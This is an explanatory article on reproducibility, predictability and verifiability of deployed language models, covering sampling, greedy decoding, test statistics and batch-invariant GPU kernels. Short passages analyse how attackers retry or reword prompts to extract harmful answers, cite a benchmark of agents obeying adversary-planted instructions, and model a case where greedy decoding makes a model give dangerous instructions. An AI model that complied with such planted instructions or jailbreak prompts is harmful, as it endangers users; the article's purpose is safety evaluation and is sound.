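# Reproducibility, predictability and verifiability of deployed language models

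## How a language model produces an answer, and what the three properties mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies train these models on very large amounts of writing and then run them for customers, who send in questions, documents or tasks and get text back. Running a trained model is called inference. A customer who sends the same question twice will often get two different answers, which may differ by only a word or reach different conclusions.

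One response is to make the model give the same answer every time, on the view that a repeatable model is safer, or at least easier to audit. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, made this claim strongly for banking, writing that varying outputs "undermine auditability and trust" and that regulators demand proof that repeated runs match. They sorted models into tiers by how often repeated runs were identical and marked the least consistent tier "Non-compliant". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) requires more for decisions such as capital allocation. The answer must be the same tomorrow, and an independent party must be able to reconstruct it from the same inputs. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment*, argues more cautiously that byte-for-byte repeatability helps auditors and helps a company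 control changes to its software, but that no regulation requires it, it is not enough to validate a system, and it is separate from accuracy.

These claims involve three properties that people often confuse. Reproducibility means that the same model, input and settings give the same output again. Predictability means that someone can say in advance, with measurable accuracy, how the model will behave on inputs it hasn't yet run. Verifiability means that a second party can check a claim about the model or its output without trusting whoever made the claim. Knowing how a model writes a single word helps explain how it can have one of these properties without the others.

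### One step of generation

Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the length of an English token as about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The strings "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can become different tokens, so two prompts that look alike to a reader may be different inputs to the model.

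The model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token as a candidate to come next. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the last stage of this calculation. The network condenses the whole text so far into a list of numbers *h*. It also has a learned list of numbers *wᵢ* and a learned constant *bᵢ* for each token *i*, and computes the logit as *zᵢ* = *wᵢ*·*h* + *bᵢ*. This calculation involves no randomness, so the same input, learned numbers and arithmetic give the same logits.

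A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one. *T* is the temperature, which the operator or the customer may be able to set. A high temperature spreads the probability over many tokens, and a low one concentrates it on the highest-scoring token.

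Suppose a model that handles refund requests is about to write its decision, and its vocabulary holds only three tokens: "approve" with a logit of 2, "deny" with 1 and "escalate" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities in the first row below. At temperature 0.5, the logits double to 4, 2 and 0 before the exponential is taken, so the gaps between them widen.

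| Temperature | approve | deny | escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as a special case and picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. The logits are the same in all three rows because the temperature only changes how the software picks a token.

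At any temperature above zero, the software picks by sampling. One way is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draw a random number in that range, and pick the option whose segment contains it. At temperature 1, "approve" covers the line up to 0.665, "deny" covers it from there to 0.910, and "escalate" covers the rest, so a draw of 0.70 gives "deny". At temperature 0.5, the same draw gives "approve", which now covers the line up to 0.867.

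The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so sampling can be exactly repeatable even at a high temperature. Hydari and Iqbal prove this by induction. If two copies of a model have the same text so far, generators in the same state and matching arithmetic, they compute the same probabilities, make the same draw and pick the same token. Their texts then still match and their generators have advanced by the same amount, so the same argument applies to the next token.

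*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for choosing each token, and most current serving software uses a variant of it. The method multiplies a random number *gᵢ* by the temperature *T*, adds the result to each logit *zᵢ*, and takes the token with the largest total *zᵢ* + *T*·*gᵢ*. The seed fixes every *gᵢ*. When *T* is zero, the random term drops out, leaving greedy decoding.

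The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, so one early difference can change everything after it. The number of possible continuations also grows very fast. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens, so nobody can learn how a model behaves by listing all its possible answers.

### What counts as the same input

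Engineers call a computation deterministic if the same complete input always leads to the same output. This definition is hard to apply to a hosted model because the customer supplies only part of the complete input.

Servers usually group requests from different customers into a batch and run them through the model together. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds up rounded numbers, which shifts the logits slightly. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a slight shift is enough to change which one ranks higher. The server is deterministic in the sense that running the same set of requests twice gives the same results, but a customer who sends one request has no control over the others in the batch and will still get varying answers. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns users that identical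 inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

The input may also include text that the customer never wrote. Operators usually place their own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message, and these can include the current date. In *Dating the Model* (2026), outputs were identical across runs once the researchers held that date constant.

Agents are even harder to reproduce. An agent is a program that lets a model act through tools, such as a search engine or a customer database, and feeds the results back to it as new text. Hydari and Iqbal describe this process as a loop. The agent starts from a state, which consists of the user's goal, the conversation so far, stored memory, the available tools and the condition of the outside world (files, databases, the clock). The model writes some text, the software interprets it as an action, a tool returns a result,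 and the result becomes part of the next state. In a refund dispute, a difference of a few tokens can make the agent escalate the case instead of looking up the order. Even if every token matches, the order database may have changed between runs, and fixing the seed does not prevent that. Repeating an agent's run therefore also requires saving and replaying the tool results, files and earlier turns.

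### Reproducibility

The strictest form is bitwise reproducibility, in which every bit of the output matches. To test for it, one sends the same request many times and compares the results. Suzuki had models judge whether documents for medical devices met given requirements, and compared repeated runs on six fields. An expert relies on the verdict, the files cited and the passages cited. The other three fields are the exact quotations, the written comment and the full output, which are stored in the record. Two runs can reach the same verdict but cite different evidence for it, so whether they match can depend on which fields are compared.

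Maintainers of a system have the clearest need for bitwise reproducibility. As Suzuki points out, if outputs already vary from run to run, a single difference after an update could come from the update or from ordinary variation, and maintainers can tell which only by repeating the runs. An investigator who wants to replay an incident has a similar need.

Statistical reproducibility, meaning that results agree within a stated error, is usually enough for comparing models. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested agents that bargain on a user's behalf. Its runs were not repeatable bit for bit, yet one small model succeeded in 54, 54 and 56 percent of cases under three different seeds. The rate at which a second model obeyed instructions planted by an adversary varied much more, at 57, 46 and 47 percent. A claim of statistical reproducibility therefore means little without the quantity and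 the margin. Even an exactly repeatable analysis may rest on outputs that nobody can regenerate. Anyone can recompute the results of *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) exactly from the saved model responses, but a fresh set of responses would be, in the paper's words, "a new sample, not a replication".

Some authors use "statistical" for a different idea, the overlap between two texts. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) counts a rerun as statistically reproducible if the share of matching characters is at least 0.98 for code or 0.10 for prose. The threshold for prose looks too low to be useful, because text from the wrong model could pass. The paper reports an average match of 0.114 between models from different providers and describes this as well below the threshold, although it is above it.

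Reproducibility also does not measure whether the answer is good. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Agents that always succeed and agents that always fail both score 1.

An insurer's online quotation form is reproducible, but outsiders can neither predict nor verify its results. Entering the same details twice in an afternoon gives the same premium, but an outsider cannot predict the premium for a different postcode or check that the figure follows the insurer's stated pricing rules.

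### Predictability

A forecast can be about one answer, such as whether the model will get a particular question right, or about a rate, such as the share of a million conversations in which it will give dangerous advice. A person about to hand over a task needs a forecast about one answer, while a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to forecast rates before the conversations take place.

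*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses six imaginary self-driving systems to show that knowing a system's average performance helps little in predicting its next trip. All six have an average performance of 62.5 percent. One does worse as the road gets more winding, so a passenger who knows the route can tell fairly well whether to get in. For two others, no simple pattern in road or fog conditions separates good journeys from bad.

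To measure predictability, someone has to write down a probability before the run and score it afterwards. A common score is the Brier score, the average of (*forecast* − *outcome*)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always answers one half scores 0.25. If an event happens 70 percent of the time and nothing distinguishes one case from the next, the best forecast is 0.7 every time, which scores 0.21 on average. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports a score of 0.199 on 39 hidden cases, slightly better than always answering one half. The forecaster was predicting how AI systems would do on test questions, before it had any graded answers. To test a predicted rate, one can publish the expected frequency and later compare it with the count from real use.

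Predictability is relative to a forecaster. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines it as the best score any forecaster can reach with a given amount of data and computing power, so a system can become more predictable without changing if someone finds a better forecasting method. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent with predictable failures may still do a great deal of damage, and they treat safety as a separate dimension that covers how often an agent breaks its constraints and how much harm follows.

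A slot machine is predictable in this sense, at least to its owner, who knows quite accurately what share of the takings it will pay out over a year. The same coin and the same pull do not give the same result again, and a player cannot check in an evening that the machine runs at the advertised odds. (Its yearly payout would repeat within a margin, so what it lacks is the bitwise kind of reproducibility. A stable rate that people can forecast will always be statistically reproducible.)

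### Verifiability

Two different claims may need checking. The first is that a stated model with stated settings produced a given output, and checking it is called inference verification. In the setup Karvonen and colleagues describe, a provider runs the model, and a verifier wants to confirm that the provider followed a specification, which lists the model's learned numbers, the numerical precision, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the seed. The verifier has to decide whether any mismatch is harmless rounding noise or a sign of something else, such as a cheaper model or a software fault. Customers who buy access through another company need this check, and so do providers, who want to catch their own faults early. Researchers test a verification method on deployments that follow the specification and on others they have deliberately altered, and count how often it flags each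 kind.

The second claim, verifiable correctness, is that the output is right, regardless of what produced it. This matters to anyone who will act on the answer. A check establishes correctness only for what it covers. In Suzuki's system, a fixed rule looks up every quotation in the source document. This confirms that the quoted sentence exists, but an expert still has to assess the judgment based on it. Verifiable correctness is measured by the checker's error rate, meaning how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones.

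Neither kind of check can replace the other. Even a perfect inference check shows only that the promised model produced a statement, which may still be false, and checking that a sum is correct doesn't show which model worked it out.

When a friend proofreads a long manuscript, the results are verifiable but not very reproducible or predictable. A second reading turns up different misprints from the first, and nobody can say beforehand which ones the friend will catch or how many. But anyone with a dictionary can check whether a word the friend marks is misspelt.

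## Theory: what determinism could and could not do for safety

### Why none of the three properties implies another

If reproducibility means bitwise reproducibility, the insurer's quotation form, the slot machine and the proofreading friend each had only one of the three properties. None of the properties therefore guarantees another, and the same is true of language models.

A model's decisions can be perfectly reproducible even if the people affected cannot predict or check them. Suppose a lender runs a model on a server that always returns the same decision for the same application. The model approves or refuses according to whether a hash of the application (a number that a scrambling formula computes from the text) is odd or even. Moving one comma changes the hash, so nobody can predict the decision on a new application better than chance without running the calculation. An applicant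 who sees only the word "refused" cannot check the decision either. Reproducibility lets people predict the answer to a prompt they have already run, but a model in public use constantly receives prompts that nobody has run.

When a model samples its answers, how often it gives a certain kind of answer can be predictable even if each individual answer is not. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts how likely a model is to misbehave over many more queries than were tested, without needing any single output to repeat.

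A model doesn't need to give the same answer every time if people can check its answers. It may produce a different exam timetable on every run, but a short program can check whether any student has two exams at once. Computer-checked proofs are similar. In *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026), the software engineer Steven Sklar makes this argument about programming, where the result has to be exact but there are many ways to reach it.

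Reproducibility can still help with verification, because someone with the same model, settings and hardware can rerun a request and compare the outputs. Customers of a hosted service usually don't have the model, though, and repeating a request might not reveal that the provider had secretly substituted a cheaper one, since the substitute could also give the same answer every time.

### How greedy decoding changes the amount of harm

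Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one harmful and one harmless, and the model gives the harmful one with probability *p* when it samples at temperature 1. Jones and colleagues call *p* the prompt's elicitation probability. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely answer, so the probability of the harmful answer becomes 0 if *p* is below one half and 1 if *p* is above one half.

Whether this reduces harm depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose two hypothetical services each receive 1,000 different prompts. In both, 50 prompts have *p* = 0.6. The other 950 have *p* = 0.10 in service A and *p* = 0.01 in service B.

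| Service | Expected harmful answers with sampling | Harmful answers with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 950 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.6 = 125 | 50 |
| B | 950 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.6 = 39.5 | 50 |

In service A, greedy decoding removes 95 harmful answers on the low-risk prompts and adds 20 on the high-risk ones. In service B, it adds the same 20 but removes only 9.5. Greedy decoding reduces the total number of harmful answers when the sum of *p* over the prompts below one half is larger than the sum of 1 − *p* over the prompts above it. Both services give 50 harmful answers under greedy decoding, so a developer who has only greedy results can't tell which case applies.

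Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through similar cases for true/false test questions, using the probability that the model answers each question correctly. If these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding leaves the average score at 1/2. If they are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, greedy decoding raises the average from 2/3 to 3/4, because the probability exceeds 1/2 for three quarters of the questions. If the probabilities were of harmful answers instead of correct ones, the second example would be another case in which greedy decoding increases harm. Miller advises testers not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise in their results. A tester who examined service A at temperature 0 would report 50 harmful answers, while customers using it at temperature 1 would get about 125.

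When each prompt has only two possible answers, greedy decoding does at most twice as much harm as sampling. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) gives a short proof of the known result that a classifier following the majority of voters errs at most twice as often as one following a randomly chosen voter. Sampling corresponds to the random voter and greedy decoding to the majority. Let *p* be the probability that sampling gives the harmful answer to a prompt. Where greedy decoding gives the harmful answer, *p* is at least one half, so 2*p* is at least 1. On all other prompts greedy decoding does no harm, and 2*p* is at least zero. Adding up over all prompts gives the factor of two. There is no such limit on how much greedy decoding can reduce harm. If every prompt has *p* = 0.49, sampling does harm 49 percent of the time and greedy decoding never does.

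### Why the calculation is looser for long answers

Real answers can run to hundreds of tokens, so many different texts can give a harmful answer. Greedy decoding picks one token at a time without comparing whole answers.

Suppose a model's reply to a dangerous request can open with "Sure" (probability 0.4), "Sorry" (0.3) or "No" (0.3). "Sorry" and "No" each lead to one fixed refusal. After "Sure", the model gives the instructions (0.4), a warning (0.3) or a harmless question (0.3). The probability *p* that it gives the instructions is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, lower than the 0.3 for each refusal. Greedy decoding still picks "Sure" and then the instructions every time. This raises the probability from 0.16 to 1, so neither the threshold of one half nor the factor of two holds. The opposite can also happen. If "Sorry" had probability 0.4 and two openings that led to instructions had 0.3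 each, greedy decoding would always refuse, although *p* was 0.6.

The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes how greedy decoding can get stuck on a low-probability path because of an early choice. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) makes the broader point that methods that adjust probabilities token by token generally do not produce the most probable whole sequence.

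Low temperatures above zero have the same problem. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that low-temperature sampling is not equivalent to sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. In the "Sure" example, a temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results, which raises the chance of the instructions from 0.16 to 0.22. Doing the same to the probabilities of the five complete answers would instead lower it to 0.11. Searching for the most likely complete answer is not an obvious remedy, because the most probable text is often short, repetitive or bland, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

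### What a tester can learn

A tester who sends the same prompt to a deterministic model ten times gets the same result each time, so the sample size is the number of distinct prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used three runs per prompt at temperature 0 to reflect common benchmark practice. On a bitwise reproducible server, the second and third runs would add no information.

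Repeats do add information when the model samples. If *p* is 0.1, ten runs have a 65 percent chance of showing at least one harmful answer. Miller shows how much repeats help with an average score, which depends on both the questions the tester chose and the answers the model happened to give. With probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance per question is 1/12 from the choice of questions and 1/6 from the answers, or 1/4 in total. Asking each question *K* times divides only the 1/6 by *K*, so the total falls towards 1/12. At temperature 0 the variance from the answers disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4 because every score is 0 or 1. The tester has the same uncertainty as with a single sampled run and can no longer reduce it by repeating. For a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error stays at 1.6 percentage points, whereas many sampled repeats would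 bring it close to 0.9.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic testing hides rare but dangerous answers. This is true if customers use the model with sampling. If customers get exactly the greedy decoding that the testers used, they will not see the rare answers to the tested prompts either. The testers may still miss a slightly different prompt for which greedy decoding produces the dangerous answer.

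A system that passes every test may still fail later, but the number of tests gives an upper confidence limit on its failure rate. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance that *n* independent tests produce no failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, a tester can rule out any *q* that makes this chance smaller than 0.05. The largest *q* that remains satisfies (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 cases.

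By this rule, 300 different prompts without a failure give an upper limit of 1 percent on the failure rate, which would still allow 10,000 failures in a million requests. Thirty prompts sent ten times each to a deterministic model count as only 30 tests, so the limit is 10 percent.

The tests must also be independent. Ten rewordings of one scenario are likely to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than ten independent tests. Miller measured a similar effect on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error, as if the test had only about a ninth as many independent questions.

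Finally, the limit applies only to requests that resemble the tests. If testers know how use will differ, they can correct for it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sorts test cases into classes and reweights the results by how often each class is expected to occur in use. Suppose a model fails on 2 percent of medical questions and 0.1 percent of other questions. If half of the test questions are medical, the raw failure rate is 1.05 percent. If only 5 percent of real requests are medical, the corrected rate is about 0.2 percent. Reweighting can't account for a kind of request that the test left out, and determinism doesn't help with that either.

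### Retries, rephrasing and votes

Someone who wants a harmful answer can try the same prompt again after a refusal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.01, this is 63 percent for 100 attempts and 95 percent for 300. Determinism would improve safety here, because a model that refuses a prompt once would refuse it on every retry.

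The gain applies only when an attacker repeats exactly the same prompt. Each rewording has its own elicitation probability *pᵢ*, and Jones and colleagues give the chance that at least one of several queries succeeds as 1 − Π(1 − *pᵢ*). With a deterministic model, every *pᵢ* is 0 or 1, so the attacker needs only one wording that works. If one wording in 100 works and the attacker picks wordings at random, 100 attempts again have a 63 percent chance of success. Joshi and colleagues warn that an exploit, once found, then works reliably. Anyone can reuse it until the developer changes the model or blocks the prompt. The same reliability also helps the developer, because a fault that appears every time is easier to study and to confirm as fixed.

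Ordinary users may ask several times and take the most common answer. If a sampled answer is wrong with probability 0.3, a majority of three is wrong 22 percent of the time and a majority of eleven 8 percent. If the probability is 0.6, a majority of eleven is wrong 75 percent of the time. As the number of votes grows, the error probability approaches 0 if it started below one half and 1 if it started above. Greedy decoding has the same effect on a two-answer question in a single run. For long answers the two methods differ. In the example with "Sure", most sampled replies are harmless, so a majority vote would very probably be against giving the instructions, while greedy decoding gives them every time. Voting also needs variation, since repeated runs of a deterministic model always give the same answer.

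Determinism also makes failures coincide. Suppose 10,000 people paste the same question about a drug recall into a chatbot, and 1 percent of sampled answers would be dangerous. Sampling would give about 100 of them dangerous advice. Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, so everyone would get the same answer, and either all 10,000 would get dangerous advice or none would. If all of them did, comparing answers with a friend would not reveal a disagreement.

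### The case for identical answers

The best arguments for determinism concern maintenance. After changing a system, engineers rerun old cases to see what has broken. If the system is deterministic, these regression tests show which cases were affected, not just a shift in an average. When Suzuki moved a pipeline to another model of graphics processor, 30 of 650 verdicts on identical prompts changed. Suzuki grants that such a difference isn't necessarily meaningful, but a reviewer knows which 30 cases to look at. Even Joshi and colleagues, who oppose determinism as a default, accept its value for debugging and regression tests.

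Replay also has to be exact, but this does not always require the model to reproduce its outputs. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) compares insurance contracts for AI agents by recording each agent's proposed actions once and replaying the recording under many contracts. The replay has to be exact to the bit, because random differences between runs could otherwise be confused with the effects of the contracts. The software that applies the contracts makes the replay exact, and the agent never has to make the same proposals again.

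*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an operator can trace a decision for an audit without an identical rerun of the model, as long as it keeps linked records of the inputs, tool interactions, checks and resulting state. Suzuki considers stored outputs weaker evidence, since they cannot show that the approved system still produces the same result or which later changes would alter it. This is a good reason to want both stored records and identical reruns while the system is running. But manufacturers must keep the technical documentation of medical devices for at least 10 years, or 15 for implants, and by then the processor needed for an identical rerun may be unavailable, leaving only the stored output.

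One moral argument for determinism is equal treatment, meaning that two people with the same case should get the same decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term "procedural regularity" for the consistent application of an announced set of rules, and says rule-based systems have it because the same inputs and rules always give the same decision. A sampled model fails this standard because it may, by chance, approve one of two identical applicants and refuse the other. But determinism guarantees equal treatment only when two files match exactly, and real applicants' files almost always differ in names, dates and phrasing. The hash-based lender would give two such applicants opposite decisions about half the time. Treating similar cases fairly requires that irrelevant details not change the decision, and repeating the same prompt does not test for that.

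Some authors hold that regulated decisions require identical answers. Khatchadourian and Franco want banks to be able to reproduce a decision months or years later. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* calls a system reproducible if fixing its input, configuration and version fixes its output, and argues that language models are inherently not reproducible because they sample. But a language model can meet this definition, because its configuration can fix the seed and the arithmetic.

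The paper's other requirements are stronger, but they concern verifiability. It calls for reserve estimates that break down into parts an independent party can reconstruct. If an insurer's deterministic model sets reserves a tenth too low, rerunning it will produce the same figure and will not expose the error. The paper's main practical example is a network-security system that was auditable because it kept a permanent ledger of network states, actions and cited evidence, and required at least two sources for every verdict. An operator could also apply these safeguards to a model whose wording varies.

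Medicines regulators have considered a rule of this kind in *Annex 22*, a draft from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates. The draft covers only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs, and concludes that factories should not use large language models in critical applications. Repeatability alone cannot justify this conclusion, because a language model on a suitable server would meet the condition, as would the hash-based lender. The lender would fail other clauses of the draft, which require test data that cover common and rare variations and satisfactory performance on new data. ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering association whose members would like to use these models, objected to the exclusion and asked for case-by-case justification based on risk. The European Medicines Agency has since reopened the question. For a workshop in mid-2026, it asked experts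 how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

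## Engineering experiments: why identical requests get different answers and what it costs to stop it

Even at temperature zero, a server can give different answers to identical requests, because the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds rounded numbers, and that order can change the sum. Since September 2025, several groups have built software that removes this variation. Some versions run a few percent slower, while others run several times slower.

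### From a rounding error to a different answer

Processors store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Real processors work in binary, but the effect is the same in decimal. Suppose a processor keeps three digits. It can store 1,000 (as 1.00 × 10³) and 1,010 (as 1.01 × 10³) but nothing in between, so it rounds any value between them to the nearer one. It has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1,012.

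If the processor adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1,000. If it adds in pairs instead, the first pair again gives 1,000, but the second gives 8. Then 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping can change the total. Thinking Machines added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

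Every logit results from a long series of such sums. Low-level routines called kernels compute these sums, usually on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with many cores that work at the same time. Kernels add in an order that keeps the cores busy, and the best order depends on how much work there is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two cores. If the batch contains one row, the kernel splits it so that each core adds one pair. If the batch contains four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds them from left to right. With the numbers above, the same row would give 1,010 when it is alone and 1,000 in a batch of four.

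In a real model, the difference usually affects only the last digits of a logit, so it changes the answer only when the top candidates are nearly tied. If "approve" has a logit of 2.013 and "deny" has 2.011, a shift of 0.003 in either can reverse their order, and the two responses can differ from that word on.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens. They ran 350 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time. They then repeated them on a server with changing batches and compared the answers, each 512 tokens long. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched to the end. But once one token differed, the next difference usually followed almost immediately.

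Solutions worded differently may still reach the same answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics test, at three levels of server load, always with greedy decoding. The load alone changed the text of 790 solutions but the final answer to only 33 problems, or 2.5 percent. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent because about as many answers became right as became wrong, so the average score alone would not have revealed the changes.

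### Why the usual explanation was incomplete

Thinking Machines points out that the kernels that produce a model's output hardly ever use atomic adds, operations in which each GPU core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Many programmers used to blame the variation in answers on the timing of these operations. Thinking Machines agrees that atomic adds make the order of addition change from run to run, because the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

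Two short tests support this. In one, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and gave bitwise identical results every time, although many cores were working at once. In the other, it multiplied the first row of a matrix on its own and then as part of the full matrix of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669 (the products being added were as large as a million each). Repeating the test gave the same discrepancy, which therefore came from the number of rows rather than from timing. On a server, the batch size sets the number of rows. Switching to CPUs or Google's TPUs doesn't avoid the problem, because they also process requests in batches.

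Later measurements mostly agree. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bitwise identical results from repeated runs when the experimenters fixed the GPU model, the software, the number format and the number of GPUs sharing the work. The exceptions came from certain kernels that unpack the model's compressed weights. Batch size stopped affecting the results when the GPU processed prompts of more than 4,000 tokens.

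*Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in image generation. The model Emu3.5 generated 100 images both one at a time and in batches. Repeating either procedure produced exactly the same images, but none of the 100 batched images matched its individually generated version.

The older explanation does hold for some parts of training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that conventional training code uses atomic adds when it calculates how to adjust the model's weights. DeepSeek replaced them with separate running totals, which the software then adds in a fixed order.

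### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

In its main experiment, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Those eight answers account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so at least 72 texts shared the Queens opening and diverged later.

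The researchers then switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This comparison is good evidence about the cause because the prompt, model and temperature stayed the same. The figure of 80 is less informative because it comes from one prompt and one model. A shorter answer, or one with fewer near-ties, would probably vary less.

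### Keeping the order of addition fixed

Thinking Machines calls a kernel batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on how many others the GPU processes with it. Only three common operations in a language model add up long lists of numbers, so the researchers had to rewrite only those.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token. The kernel squares the numbers, averages the squares and divides each number by the square root of that average. With a large batch, each core can handle whole lists. With a small batch there are fewer lists than cores, so a standard kernel splits each list among several cores to avoid leaving some idle, and this changes the order in which the squares are added. The batch-invariant version never splits a list, so some cores sit idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

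Matrix multiplication makes up much of the remaining work. The kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a core, which does all the additions for it. A small batch again gives too few tiles to occupy every core, so standard kernels split the sums between cores. They may also switch to a hardware instruction for smaller tiles, and that instruction can add in a different order. Thinking Machines used one tile size and one instruction for every batch, which made its kernel about 20 percent slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library.

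Gond and colleagues measured a much larger loss with the same kernels. On matrices from Llama-3.1-8B, cuBLAS peaked at 527 trillion operations a second and the batch-invariant kernel at 194 trillion, which is 63 percent less. The researchers attribute the gap partly to newer hardware features that the batch-invariant kernel doesn't use. If so, better programming could recover some of the lost speed.

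Attention, which lets the model use earlier tokens when it computes the next one, is the hardest of the three. The server stores numbers for every earlier token in a key-value cache, and the attention kernel takes a weighted sum over them. During generation each request adds only one new token at a time, which leaves little work to share out. Standard kernels therefore divide the cached entries among cores, and the number of pieces depends on how many cores are free. A cache of 1,000 entries might become four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and two pieces of 500 on a busy one. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces, so the same cache becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232 however busy the server is.

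The kernel must also treat old and new entries alike. Suppose it works in blocks of 32, with 80 entries already in the cache and 48 new ones. Handling the two groups separately takes three blocks for the old entries and two for the new, whereas handling all 128 together takes four, and this different grouping changes the sums. Thinking Machines solved this by writing the new entries into the cache before the attention kernel starts, so the layout is always the same.

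DeepSeek, a major developer, considered bitwise reproducibility worth building into its main models, and used batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving V4. Its engineers also stopped splitting the cache, which could leave most of the GPU idle during the last few requests in a batch. They wrote a second attention kernel for those requests, which spreads one request over several cores but adds numbers in exactly the same order as the first kernel. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead as negligible but gives no measurement.

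### Later methods

Two open-source programs, SGLang and vLLM, run many of the language models that companies host themselves. SGLang gained a deterministic mode within weeks of the Feynman experiment. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a mode that uses Thinking Machines' kernels for some operations and computes attention in fixed pieces. If the server has to split a long prompt, it does so only at the boundaries of those pieces. The mode also accepts a seed for each request, which makes sampled answers reproducible too. In 50 trials with Qwen3-8B, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a single test, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

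vLLM offers a similar mode. The project's documentation, vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, still labels it as beta, but lists dozens of models that the developers have tested and supports chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel.

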